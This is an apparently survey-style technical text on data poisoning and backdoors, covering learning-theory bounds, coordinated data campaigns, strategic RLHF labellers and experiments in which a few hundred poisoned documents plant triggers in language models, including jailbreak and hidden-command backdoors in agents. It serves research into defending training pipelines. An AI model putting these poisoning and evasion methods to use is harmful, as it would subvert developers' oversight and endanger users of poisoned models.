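No practical test that relies only on a model's inputs and outputs can catch every backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a cryptographic result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that shows this. Someone who can modify a model at will can insert a backdoor so that a tester with only this access cannot feasibly find any input on which the new model differs from the old one. A data contributor has much less control, so the result does not show that poisoned data could hide a backdoor equally well.

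### Attacks on a known input

Learning theory describes more exactly how much an attacker gains by knowing the input in advance. Hanneke and colleagues study a learner that receives n labelled examples and must then classify one new input as 0 or 1. They first assume that some rule in a known class labels everything correctly. The attacker sees the training set and the new input, and may replace up to a fraction η of the training examples. The learner does not know which input the attacker is targeting.

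The best error a learner can guarantee is of order dη against an attacker who knows the input, where d is the VC dimension of the class of rules, but only of order η against one who does not. For deterministic learners and an attacker who can choose which examples to corrupt, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* gives the best achievable error as 2η under mild conditions.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a class of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Suppose each rule is a straight line across a sheet of paper, with points on one side labelled 0 and points on the other labelled 1. If three points are not in a row, lines can produce all eight possible labellings. No four points allow all sixteen, so the VC dimension is 3.

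An example shows why d matters. Suppose a training set contains a million product reviews, of which 50 are about each of 100 little-known products and the rest are about one famous product. Each product is either good or bad, independently of the others, and honest reviewers always report which. Any combination of verdicts is possible, so d is 101. Users ask about the products in proportion to their reviews, and the learner answers with the majority verdict among that product's reviews. The attacker may replace 100 reviews, so η is 0.01%.

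The attacker must replace 26 of a little-known product's 50 reviews to reverse the verdict on it. An attacker who does not know what the user will ask can do this for only three products, which account for 0.015% of questions. An attacker who knows the question can replace reviews of the relevant product, so all questions about the 100 little-known products are vulnerable, which is 0.5% of the total. If there were 1,000 such products, an attacker who knows the question could reach ten times as many questions, but one who does not would still reach only three products.

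A better learner would not prevent this. The attacker can replace all 50 reviews of the product with ones that look the same whether the product is good or bad. The other reviews do not help, because the products' qualities are independent. The learner can only guess, so it gets at least half of the questions about this product wrong, or at least 0.25% of all questions. In practice, a contributor can usually add reviews but not replace other people's. This changes the numbers only slightly, because 51 false reviews are enough to outnumber the 50 honest ones.

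Hanneke and colleagues prove their lower bound with a similar arrangement of one common input and many rare ones. An attacker can make any learner err with probability at least dη/32, or 1/100 if that is smaller. For the upper bound, they split the data into about 7ηn parts, train a separate rule on each, and combine the rules by vote. The attacker can then corrupt only about a seventh of the rules. But each rule is trained on only about 1/(7η) examples, and the best learner with m examples can have error up to about d/m, which here is 7dη. The voting argument multiplies this by 6, so the final bound is 42dη.

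In the review example, these two bounds are about 0.03% and 42%. They establish how the error grows much more precisely than how large it is, and Hanneke and colleagues did not try to find the best constants. For large neural networks, the upper bound gives no guarantee. A network's VC dimension generally grows at least as fast as its number of parameters, so with a billion parameters dη is far above 1 even at a share of 0.01%.

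*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* shows that a suitable learner's error can still fall to zero if the attacker has a fixed number of examples and the training set keeps growing, because the corrupted fraction falls to zero. If the attacker keeps a constant fraction, no amount of data is enough to bring the error to zero.

### When no rule is perfect

People often disagree, and when they do, no rule predicts every answer. For this case, *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) measures excess error, which is the learner's error under attack minus the error of the best rule in the class. It proves that the lowest excess error a learner can guarantee is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, and that the learner must make random choices to achieve it.

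The simplest case is a biased coin. The learner sees many past tosses and predicts one new toss, while the attacker knows the new toss and can alter a fraction η of the past ones. If the coin is almost fair, a deterministic learner that predicts the more common side can be wrong almost every time, because the counts are nearly even and the attacker can make the wrong side more common. A randomized learner can instead predict heads with a probability F(p) that changes more gradually with p, the fraction of heads in the tosses it sees.

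F must rise from near 0 to near 1 as p goes from ½ − √η to ½ + √η, since otherwise the learner would have an excess error of order √η even without an attack. The interval has width 2√η, so somewhere within it, changing p by η must change F by at least about √η/2. The attacker can cause such a change and chooses its direction after seeing the toss the learner must predict, so the excess error is of order √η.

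With d coins, each coin receives about n/d of the n tosses. An attacker who knows which coin matters can make all ηn changes to that coin's tosses, controlling a fraction dη of them. Replacing η with dη gives √(dη). The full proof also draws the coins' biases at random, so that the learner cannot infer anything about one coin from the others.

For d = 100 and η = 0.01%, ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is 0.01% against an attacker without a target, 1% against an attacker with a target when some rule is perfect, and 10% against an attacker with a target when no rule is. With the proven constant, the error in the last case is at least 0.28% for a large enough training set. The learner that nearly achieves the best rate picks a rule at random, favoring rules with fewer training errors, so a few altered examples change each rule's probability only slightly.

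All these rates are tailored averages, which average the effect of the worst attack for each input, so they don't bound the effect on every input. In the review example, the tailored average is at most 0.5%, but the attacker can completely reverse the answer about any little-known product.

A small average change can nevertheless help to protect an individual input. Christiano and colleagues analyse a game in which an attacker replaces a rule with another that differs from it on at most a fraction ε of inputs, including one trigger. The defender must decide whether a given input is the trigger. Almost all of the altered rule's answers are still correct, so the defender can learn the original rule from them and compare its prediction for this input with the altered rule's answer. With unlimited computing power, the defender fails with a probability of order dε, where d is the VC dimension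 of the class of possible rules. But the game draws the trigger at random, whereas a contributor who plants a backdoor usually picks it. Christiano and colleagues say that if the attacker could choose the trigger, inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy.

### Prediction stability and ordinary stability

An attack can succeed because the learner would have been wrong anyway or because the altered data changed its answer. Hanneke and colleagues separate these two cases. Prediction stability measures only whether an attack can change the answer, regardless of whether the original answer was right, so a learner that always answers 0 is perfectly stable but useless. The error under attack is at least the larger of the ordinary error and the probability that an attack can change the answer, and at most their sum.

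This differs from the older idea of algorithmic stability, which Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) used in *Stability and Generalization* to bound how well a learner does on new data. Definitions of stability are based on changing one training example at a time, but they differ in what they average over. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) contrasts an average version with uniform stability, which requires the same limit to hold in every case.

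| Property | Examples changed | Choice of change | Training set | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average stability | One | Random | Random | Random |
| Prediction stability | Up to ηn | Worst for the given input | Random | Random |
| Uniform stability | One | Worst | Worst | Worst |

Average stability offers little protection against a targeted attacker. In the review example, replacing one random review with another almost never changes a verdict, but 26 well-chosen replacements do. Uniform stability is much more useful. If changing one example changes the loss on any input by at most γ, changing k examples one after another changes it by at most kγ. If γ is one in a million, a contributor who alters 100 examples can change the loss on any input by at most 0.0001. For a learner that answers 0 or 1 at random, with the probability of error as its loss, this bound also limits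 the shift.

Such learners exist in theory. *PAC learning with stable and private predictions* (2019) proves that for every class of finite VC dimension and any γ above zero, some uniformly stable learner gets arbitrarily close to the best rule's average error, given enough data. The proof does not show that ordinary training has this property. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that uniform stability can be too strong a condition for large models whose loss has many separate valleys.

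### Whether the maximum is too strict

The main objection to measuring the worst input is that the maximum is high even for harmless contributors. Suppose a local historian's website is the only source for the year in which a village bridge was built. A model gives the correct year with probability 2% if trained without the website and 97% if trained with it. The shift is at least 0.95, and everyone is better off. A pointwise bound of 0.05 would limit the probability of the correct year to 7%. Since language models memorise rare facts, most contributors of unusual information probably have a large influence on some input, so we cannot distinguish the historian from an attacker by the maximum alone.

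Limiting influence everywhere also loses information that only rare examples carry, and Halder and colleagues' clipping threshold τ gives an idea of how much. If the probability of a value above u falls as u^(−q), clipping biases the learner's estimate on clean data by an amount proportional to τ^(−(q−1)). If q is 2, halving the threshold halves the influence of the largest values but doubles the bias.

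One reply is to exempt inputs that only one source covers. Guarantees for individual inputs already permit something like this, since a learner may report that its answer to a particular question could change if a single training example did. Questions about the historian's bridge would be exempt, and the bound would apply to questions that many people have written about. But a contributor could then create an exemption by inventing a phrase. Adding a nonsense word to a question about a common medicine should not remove its protection, so the rule would have to depend on the question's subject and ignore the added word. That requires a reliable way to decide which documents are relevant to which question.

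The bound also has to hold where other sources exist but are few. In the example with 100,000 documents on one phrase, about 100 other documents contain it. If 100 different people wrote them, a learner that weighted all contributors equally would reduce the large contributor's weight from 99.9% to just under 1%, but it would ignore how much each contributor had written.

Another reply is to limit the kind of change instead of its size. The developer picks a set B of unwanted answers, such as commands that delete files, and requires that on every input x

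p(B|x) − q(B|x) ≤ δ

where p and q are the model's output distributions with and without the contributor's data. This is weaker than a limit on total variation distance, which covers every possible set of answers at once. The historian can still teach the model when the bridge was built, because a date is not in B, while a trigger that makes the model delete files would break the limit however rare it was.

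B must be specified in advance, which is fairly easy for dangerous commands but much harder for false claims, because a false date for the bridge looks just like a true one.

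## The case for the inputs a contributor cares about

An average over typical inputs gives almost no weight to rare questions, while a maximum can depend on a question that nobody will ever ask. Many people with a stake in a model's answers care about questions that are rare but do get asked. A hotel owner who writes travel articles cares how the model answers questions about hotels in one town, and a freelancer cares how a job platform's software reads resumes like their own. One can measure influence in these cases by averaging the shift over only the inputs that matter to the person.

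A measure taken over the inputs a contributor cares about is still an average, but those inputs may be a tiny part of typical use. How far a small contributor can move this average depends mostly on how rare those inputs are in everyone else's data.

### Planting a signal

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out this dependence for people who coordinate the data they give to a platform. A firm trains a classifier on examples from a large population, one per person, each with an input x and a label y. A random fraction α of these people agree on how to alter their examples. We can treat this group as one contributor with share α, so the firm trains on the mixture (1 − α)P₀ + αQ, where Q is the distribution of the altered examples.

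The group wants the classifier f to give a chosen label y\* to any input that carries a certain signal, such as an unusual symbol in a resume. A function g adds the signal to an input, and each member replaces their example (x, y) with (g(x), y\*). The group's success is

S(α) = the probability that f(g(x)) = y\*, for x drawn from P₀

In other words, one takes ordinary inputs, adds the signal to each and counts how often the classifier gives the desired label. The bound on S(α) uses three more quantities:

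- The signal set X\* contains every input that g can produce, and ξ is an upper limit on its probability under P₀. A small ξ means that the signal is rare in other people's data.
- The gap Δ measures how strongly other people's data contradict y\*. At each input in the signal set, one subtracts the frequency of y\* from the frequency of the most common label. Δ is the largest of these differences. It is 0 if y\* is already the most common label throughout the signal set, and 1 if at some input everyone else always gives the same different label.
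- The error ε measures how far the classifier is from optimal. An ε-optimal classifier picks the most likely label under some distribution within total variation distance ε of the training distribution.

Hardt and colleagues' bound is

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) Δξ − ε/(1 − ε)

Suppose the signal appears in 0.001% of other people's examples, these examples always contradict the group (Δ = 1), and the classifier is optimal (ε = 0). The group then reaches 90% success if the middle term is at most 0.1, so a share of about 0.01% is enough. In a training set of a million examples, the group would alter about 100, and about ten of the others would carry the signal.

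The proof depends on the group's local share. All of the group's examples at an input x carry the label y\*, so an optimal classifier chooses y\* whenever

αQ(x) > (1 − α)P₀(x)Δₓ

where Δₓ is the gap at x. If Δₓ is 1, the group needs a local share above one half, and if Δₓ is 0.2, a local share above one sixth is enough. Now divide the right side by the left. The group can fail only where this ratio is at least 1, so by Markov's inequality its failure rate is at most the average of the ratio over inputs drawn from Q. In that average Q(x) cancels, which leaves at most ((1 − α)/α)Δξ.

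The example also shows why the group may need ten times as many examples as its opponents. If its 100 examples each concern a different input, and the ten contradicting examples concern ten of those inputs, the group ties on ten and is sure of only the other 90. If all ten contradicting examples concerned the same input, the group would lose only that one.

If the classifier's other answers stay the same, the group has changed at most 0.001% of the answers to typical inputs. But when an input contains the signal, the classifier gives the answer the group wants at least 90% of the time.

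### A problem with the error term

The term ε/(1 − ε) is too small when the group is small. With the numbers above and ε = 1%, the formula gives a success rate of about 89%. But the definition measures closeness to optimal only over the training data as a whole, and inputs with the signal make up only about 0.011% of that data. A classifier could therefore mislabel every one of them and still be well within 1% of optimal.

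Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, avoid the problem by requiring the classifier to be within ε of optimal on each input in the signal set separately. For a single group, their bound becomes

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) ξ (Δ + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)

which gives just under 90% in the same example. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate the original theorem in a similar form. Even a theorem about a small set of inputs therefore needs an assumption about how the learner behaves on that set, and good average accuracy does not supply it.

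### Larger sets and weaker control

Hardt and colleagues also consider a group that wants a better outcome for a vulnerable part of the population. The signal set then consists of inputs from those people, with no need for an artificial signal. If those people make up 1% of the data and the gap is 0.2, the bound guarantees 90% success when the group's share is about 2%, two hundred times the share in the first example.

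Control over labels matters too. If members can change only their inputs, they can add the signal to examples that already have the label y\* and leave the others alone. With ε = 0, the bound is then

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα)) ξ

where p is a lower limit on how often y\* occurs at any input in other people's data. With p = 10% and the same rare signal as before, 90% success takes a share of about 0.09% instead of 0.01%.

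Making a classifier ignore information is much harder. For example, video makers might want a platform to disregard the length of their videos. Success means that the classifier gives the same label with and without the information, measured over all typical inputs. Let τ be the largest change in any label's probability from removing the information, averaged over typical inputs. If τ is 1%, the bound guarantees 90% success only if the group contributes about 17% of the data. A small share has little effect on common inputs because everyone else's data also influence how the classifier labels them.

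### The resume experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 resumes from a platform for freelancers. They fine-tuned a small language model, DistilBERT, to predict which of ten computing skills each person had. The group's signal was a rare dash-like symbol placed after every twentieth word. To measure success, the researchers inserted the symbol into all 4,783 test resumes and counted how often the model predicted the target skill.

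Over more than 2,000 training runs, the group had near-perfect success by altering fewer than 100 of 25,000 resumes, provided it could change labels as well as text. If it could change only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the resumes that already had the target skill, or between 1% and 5% of the whole training set. Even then, it reliably got the skill onto the model's list of predictions but not to the top of it.

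Several results agreed with the theory. Randomising some of the other labels, which weakens the evidence against y\*, made the text-only strategy much more successful. More training also helped the group, as expected if a better classifier learns rare patterns more faithfully. The spacing of the symbol hardly mattered, since the symbol was rare however often a member repeated it. But the task has only ten labels, and the group wanted the same one for every resume with the symbol. Making a model write a particular false paragraph could take more or less data.

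### Choosing among models with similar average loss

Another of Hardt and colleagues' results concerns whole models instead of single labels. Let θ\* be the parameters that the group wants the firm to choose. On everyone else's data, the gradient of the average loss at θ\* has some size G₀, which measures how strongly those data pull the model away from θ\*. If the group can supply examples whose gradient has size G₁ and points in exactly the opposite direction, the two pulls balance when αG₁ = (1 − α)G₀. The share that suffices is therefore

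α = G₀ / (G₀ + G₁)

This holds for convex losses, where any point at which the gradients cancel is a minimum. G₀ is small near the best model for everyone else's data, so a small group can make the firm choose any model with nearly optimal average loss, as long as the group can produce the opposing gradient.

Such models can differ completely on rare inputs. Suppose one parameter of a linear model affects the prediction only when a certain symbol is present, which happens in one ordinary input in 100,000. A value of 0 fits the ordinary data best, but the group wants the value to be 1. The loss is half the squared error, so at a value of 1 the ordinary data's average gradient for this parameter is 0.00001. If every example from the group contains the symbol and has 2 as its correct answer, each has a gradient of −1, so the group can hold the parameter at 1 by supplying about 0.001% of the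 training data. The average loss on ordinary data rises by 0.000005, while every prediction for an input with the symbol changes by 1.

For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, Hardt and colleagues prove a similar result only for a group that can see the model at each training step and choose new data in response. A contributor whose documents enter a fixed training set cannot do that.

### Several groups with different aims

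Other contributors may care about the same inputs. Battiloro and colleagues' bound for this case, with ε = 0, is

S ≥ 1 − ξ₁Δ(1 − A)/α₁ − ξ₂D/α₁

where α₁ is the group's share, A is the total share of all groups and D is the share of groups that want a different label. ξ₁ is the frequency of the signal set in ordinary data, and ξ₂ is an upper limit on its frequency in any other group's altered data. If two groups of equal size plant the same signal for different labels, ξ₂ is 1 and D equals α₁, so the guarantee disappears. If their signals never overlap, ξ₂ is 0 and neither hinders the other.

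Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extend the analysis to finite data and give credit for allies. For equally large groups, they find three cases:

| Aims of the groups | What counts towards each group's success |
|---|---|
| Same label on the same inputs | The combined share of all groups |
| Signals that do not overlap | The group's own share |
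| Different labels on the same inputs | No guarantee for any group |

Battiloro and colleagues also compared their guarantees with the success of groups against trained classifiers, in 30 set-ups with synthetic data and 30 with US census data. Success against boosted decision trees never fell below the guarantee. Success against logistic regression fell below it twice, both times on synthetic data that a linear model fit poorly. But in 17 of the 60 set-ups, the guarantee was too weak to be informative.

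Poor coordination within a group can resemble a conflict among its members. Karan and colleagues repeated the resume experiment with some members using the wrong symbol and a random label. When the group made up 0.5% of the data, enough of these mistakes cut its success from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group that made up 0.25% of the data, with 10% of members making mistakes, did better than a group that made up 0.5%, with 40% making mistakes, even though the larger group supplied more correct examples (0.3% of the data against 0.225%). The faulty examples must therefore have done harm, presumably because the model partly treated the wrong symbols as the right one.

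Group members can plan such a campaign without knowing everyone else's data. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) gives a finite-sample version of the single-group bound, and members can estimate from their own examples how much resistance to expect. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) found in *Crowding Out the Noise* that planting a signal is harder when the firm uses differentially private training.

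### Which measure an incentive argument needs

A developer may want to show that no contributor can gain much by sending misleading data instead of honest data. A contributor's gain depends on the answers it cares about, so the argument needs an average that weights each answer by how much the contributor cares about it.

Let ν(x) be the weight the contributor puts on input x, with the weights adding up to 1. Let u(x, y) be the value to the contributor of answer y to input x, on a scale from 0 to 1. Write p for the model's output distribution after honest data, p′ for the distribution after misleading data and q for the distribution without the contributor. Because u lies between 0 and 1, the gain on a single input is at most the total variation distance between p and p′. By the triangle inequality,

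TV(p, p′) ≤ TV(p, q) + TV(q, p′)

The right side is the shift from the honest data plus the shift from the misleading data. Both matter because a contributor can gain by withholding honest documents that hurt its interests or by adding false ones that help.

Now suppose that no input gets more than B times its typical weight, so ν(x) ≤ B·P₀(x) for every x. As with use that differs from the training data, this multiplies the α/(1 − α) limit on each average shift by at most B. For the idealised learner, therefore,

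gain ≤ 2Bα/(1 − α)

If a contributor has a share of 0.01% and their concerns match typical use, B is 1 and the gain is at most 0.02% of the largest conceivable gain. Averages are enough for this argument. If the contributor instead cares equally about every question on a topic that makes up 1% of typical use, B is 100 and the limit is 2%, which may still be good enough.

The bound becomes useless when the contributor cares about only a tiny fraction of inputs. If that fraction is one in 100,000, B is 100,000 and the bound is 20, although no gain can be larger than 1. To lower the bound to 0.01, the developer would have to limit each contributor to about 50 documents in a billion.

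A better proof would not help much, because for the idealised learner, the earlier formula for documents concentrated on one topic, α/(α + (1 − α)r), also gives the largest average local share a contributor can reach on any set with typical probability r. The table shows this value for α = 0.01%.

| Part of typical use that the contributor cares about | B | Bound on the gain | Largest average local share there |
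|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 100 | 2% | 0.99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 20% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | None | 50% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | None | 91% |

If other people's data never give the answer the contributor wants, the average shift on the set equals the average local share. In the last row, a contributor that would otherwise send nothing relevant could therefore gain 91% of what it cares about.

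A developer usually does not know ν. If it knows only that B is at most some number, it has to prepare for the contributor with the most to gain, who cares only about the 1/B of typical use with the largest shifts. It then needs to limit the average shift over that part of typical use, a measure similar to expected shortfall in finance. When B is 1, this is the ordinary average. As B grows, it approaches the largest shift on any input that occurs in typical use. A developer that cannot justify any limit on B needs a pointwise bound. If no contributor can shift any output by more than δ, the gain from misleading data is at most 2δ, whatever the contributor cares about.

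### Measuring known groups of inputs

Sometimes a developer knows in advance which inputs contributors are likely to care about. Companies care about their products, political parties about their candidates and residents about their towns. The developer can then list the subpopulations of inputs on these subjects, average the shift within each and report the largest average.

Estimating the average shift on subjects a contributor cares about takes much less computation than searching for the worst possible input. If a subject occurs once in 100,000 prompts, collecting 10,000 examples from random traffic would take about a billion prompts. A developer who knows the subject can instead write 10,000 relevant prompts and estimate the average shift on them with a standard error of at most 0.005. The number of prompts needed then grows with the number of subjects and doesn't depend on how rare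 each one is.

A small average shift in a model's answers on one subject doesn't guarantee a small shift on a narrower subject within it. A contributor's data may barely change the answers across all questions about a town's hotels but completely change those about one hotel. The list of inputs to test will also omit any trigger that no one thought of.

### Strategic answers in preference data

The choice of measure also matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where labellers compare pairs of responses and an algorithm uses their choices to learn which responses the model should give. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study what happens when a labeller misreports their preferences to get a model they like better.

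Each of k labellers has a reward function that gives a value to every response in every situation. A labeller's utility is

J(ρ, π) = the expected total reward under policy π, averaged over starting situations drawn from ρ

The policy π is the rule by which the model responds, and ρ is a distribution of starting situations, such as prompts. All labellers have the same ρ, so each labeller's utility is an average over the same typical inputs, although labellers can value the responses differently. The aim is to find the policy with the highest average utility across labellers.

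An algorithm is ε-strategyproof if answering as if they had a different reward function never raises a labeller's expected utility by more than ε, whatever the other labellers report. When ε = 0, honest answers are always at least as good for the labeller as any others.

Existing methods do not have this property. In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, two labellers judge two possible responses, and the values are the same for every prompt:

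| Response | Labeller 1's true value | Labeller 2's true value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |

If both labellers answer honestly, the algorithm chooses a. If labeller 1 answers as though a were worthless, the reported average for a falls to 0.25 and the algorithm chooses b. Labeller 1's utility rises from 0.50 to 0.75, but the true average falls from 0.50 to 0.375.

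The damage can be far greater with more labellers. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic labeller among k can reduce the average utality almost to zero, even when a nearly perfect policy exists. The labeller does this by greatly exaggerating a preference about a feature of the responses that nobody actually cares about.

Such a labeller may supply only a thousandth of the comparisons and still change the response to every prompt. The algorithm selects the response with the highest total reward, so a small change in the totals can reverse its choice on every prompt. The bound α/(1 − α) does not apply, because the algorithm does not reproduce each labeller's preferences in proportion to their share of the data. For this kind of learner, capping a labeller's share may fail to limit even their average influence.

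If an algorithm prevents all gains from misreporting (ε = 0), its average utility in the worst case is at most 1/k of the best possible, where k is the number of labellers, however many comparisons it has. With 100 labellers, that is at most 1% of the best, although an algorithm may do much better in ordinary cases. The proof treats the algorithm as a voting rule and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a rule that gives voters no reason to lie must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule does badly when everyone else disagrees with that voter, and the second does badly when both options are poor.

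Accepting a small ε reduces the loss in policy performance. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each labeller's reward function separately and taking the median for each feature, so that a labeller who already wants more of a feature than most cannot move the result by exaggerating. The algorithm then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable estimates consistent with the data. The method also assumes, roughly, that policies can adjust the average level of each feature independently.

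With d features and n comparisons per labeller, a labeller's possible gain from misreporting is of order √(d/n), multiplied by a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible policies. With k labellers, the loss in average utility is at most of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring coverage, constants and logarithms. For ten features and 1,000 labellers, the first term is 0.1, but bringing the second down to 0.1 would take about a billion comparisons from each labeller. The bound is therefore of little use at that scale, though the method may do better in practice.

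A small ε also offers little protection to people with narrow stakes. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, each conversation consists of one response, and ε is 0.01. A labeller who cares only about prompts that occur once in 100,000 can gain at most 0.00001, because the utility averages over all prompts. The algorithm therefore meets the definition for this labeller even if a false report completely changes the responses to those prompts. Rescaling the labeller's utility so that getting everything they want counts as 1 raises the permitted gain to 1,000. With ε = 0, rescaling makes no difference, so the guarantee also covers narrow stakes, but only if one accepts the factor of k.

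## What poisoning experiments on language models show about share and count

A cap on a contributor's share limits the average shift for a learner that reproduces its training distribution exactly, but language models do not reproduce theirs exactly. Several groups have measured how much poisoned data it takes to change a language model, varying the poisoned share separately from the number of poisoned examples. Most tested each model on prompts with and without the trigger.

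The test with the trigger usually measures how often the model does what the attacker wanted, which gives a lower limit on the shift. If the attacker's intended answer has probability 0 without the poisoned data and 0.9 with it, the shift is at least 0.9. The ordinary test is often a benchmark score, which is only weak evidence about average influence.

### A near-constant number of documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of them trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest of these had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The other half had 600 million or 2 billion parameters and trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of clean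 data and number of poisoned documents. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger. To test it, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of the continuations, which is high for gibberish. A rise of 50 in perplexity already meant visibly worse text.

Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, but none learned it from 100. The table gives approximate values from charts published by Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study.

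| Model | Share of tokens in the 250 documents | Rise in perplexity with the trigger | Perplexity without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 0.0035% | 240 | 25 to 50 |
| 2 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 | 10 to 30 |
| 7 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 | below 30 |
| 13 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 | below 30 |

The poisoned share fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest, but the effect did not weaken. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training, after roughly 100 to 250 poisoned documents.

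A percentage cap that blocks this attack on a small model can allow it on a large one. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so a cap of 0.001% would let a contributor send about 70 of them to the smallest model, fewer than the 100 that failed. The same cap would allow about 1,550 documents for the largest model, six times the number that worked.

If nobody else uses the trigger, the signal-set theorem of Hardt and colleagues guarantees that the attack succeeds at any share above zero, provided the classifier is optimal on every input with the signal. Real models evidently need a minimum number of examples to learn the pattern, but beyond that number, more clean data without the trigger provides little evidence against it.

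Souly and colleagues also continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, adding a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack required more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update. The researchers suspect that the number of updates involving poisoned data also matters.

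Without the trigger, the model kept writing English about as reliably as before. Phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the switch at first, but rarely did after more clean training. On eight standard benchmarks, a model with the backdoor scored within one percentage point of the same model without it.

### Fine-tuning and fading

The count mattered more than the share in fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. In one run with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93% of those with a similar phrase. A language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the training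 set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

The researchers fitted a formula to the Llama results that gives the success rate as 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β), where n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, reaching a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a training set of 1,000 and about 20 in one of 100,000. Small changes to the data could have produced a different formula, so this one should not be used far outside this range. How many poisoned examples suffice also depends on the training settings. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number from 20 to 90.

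Clean data had a much larger effect when it came after the poison. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread over the batches. When Llama was trained on all the poisoned examples first, 100,000 later clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's backdoor to below 30%. A contributor's share is the same whether its documents come first or last, so it cannot be used to predict these effects.

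### The number depends on the behaviour

Other fine-tuning studies also found thresholds in the number of poisoned examples, but at different values. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Above this threshold, when the trigger was present, the models almost always began their reply to a harmful request with a word of agreement, but they went on to give harmful content only 60% to 80% of the time.

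*SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden tool call, in a 4-billion-parameter model. A run counted as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run with up to about 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up 49% of the training set. Success was common from about 1,000 examples, although near the threshold it depended on the random seed.

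When there were at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with a backdoor showed the behaviour on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. In these runs, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the model could be made to misbehave at all, while the balance between poisoned and benign examples affected how often it did so without the trigger. Share may therefore predict average influence better than it predicts pointwise influence, as the bounds for the idealised learner suggest.

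### A backdoor that has to survive further training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) attempted a harder attack. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used three stages of clean training to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run a command the attacker had chosen. One trigger was a type of file path that could occur in an ordinary request, and the other was a string of rare characters.

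Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the prompts that led to the command at least once. This is a reasonable measure of danger because an attacker may need only one success in many attempts, but the single-attempt rate is a closer measure of the shift.

| Model | File path, one attempt | File path, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts |
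|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Ordinary tests showed almost no sign of the backdoor. The finished agents never produced the command on a standard set of 300 tasks, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on prompts that resembled the triggered ones but lacked the trigger. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models trained on poisoned data averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. At the other sizes, the averages also differed by no more than one point.

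Every model in the table was trained on the same share and amount of poisoned text, but single-attempt success ranged from 0.1% to 50.9%, depending on model size and the choice of trigger. Using another kind of poisoned document lowered success over 32 attempts from 92.7% to 3.2% for the largest model and the file-path trigger.

Results also varied between prompts with the same trigger. In one run with the rare string, the single-attempt success rate was 4.0%. If every prompt had been equally vulnerable, about 73% of them would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 20% did. Most of the successes must have come from a minority of prompts, so even an average over triggered prompts can understate the shift on the most vulnerable ones.

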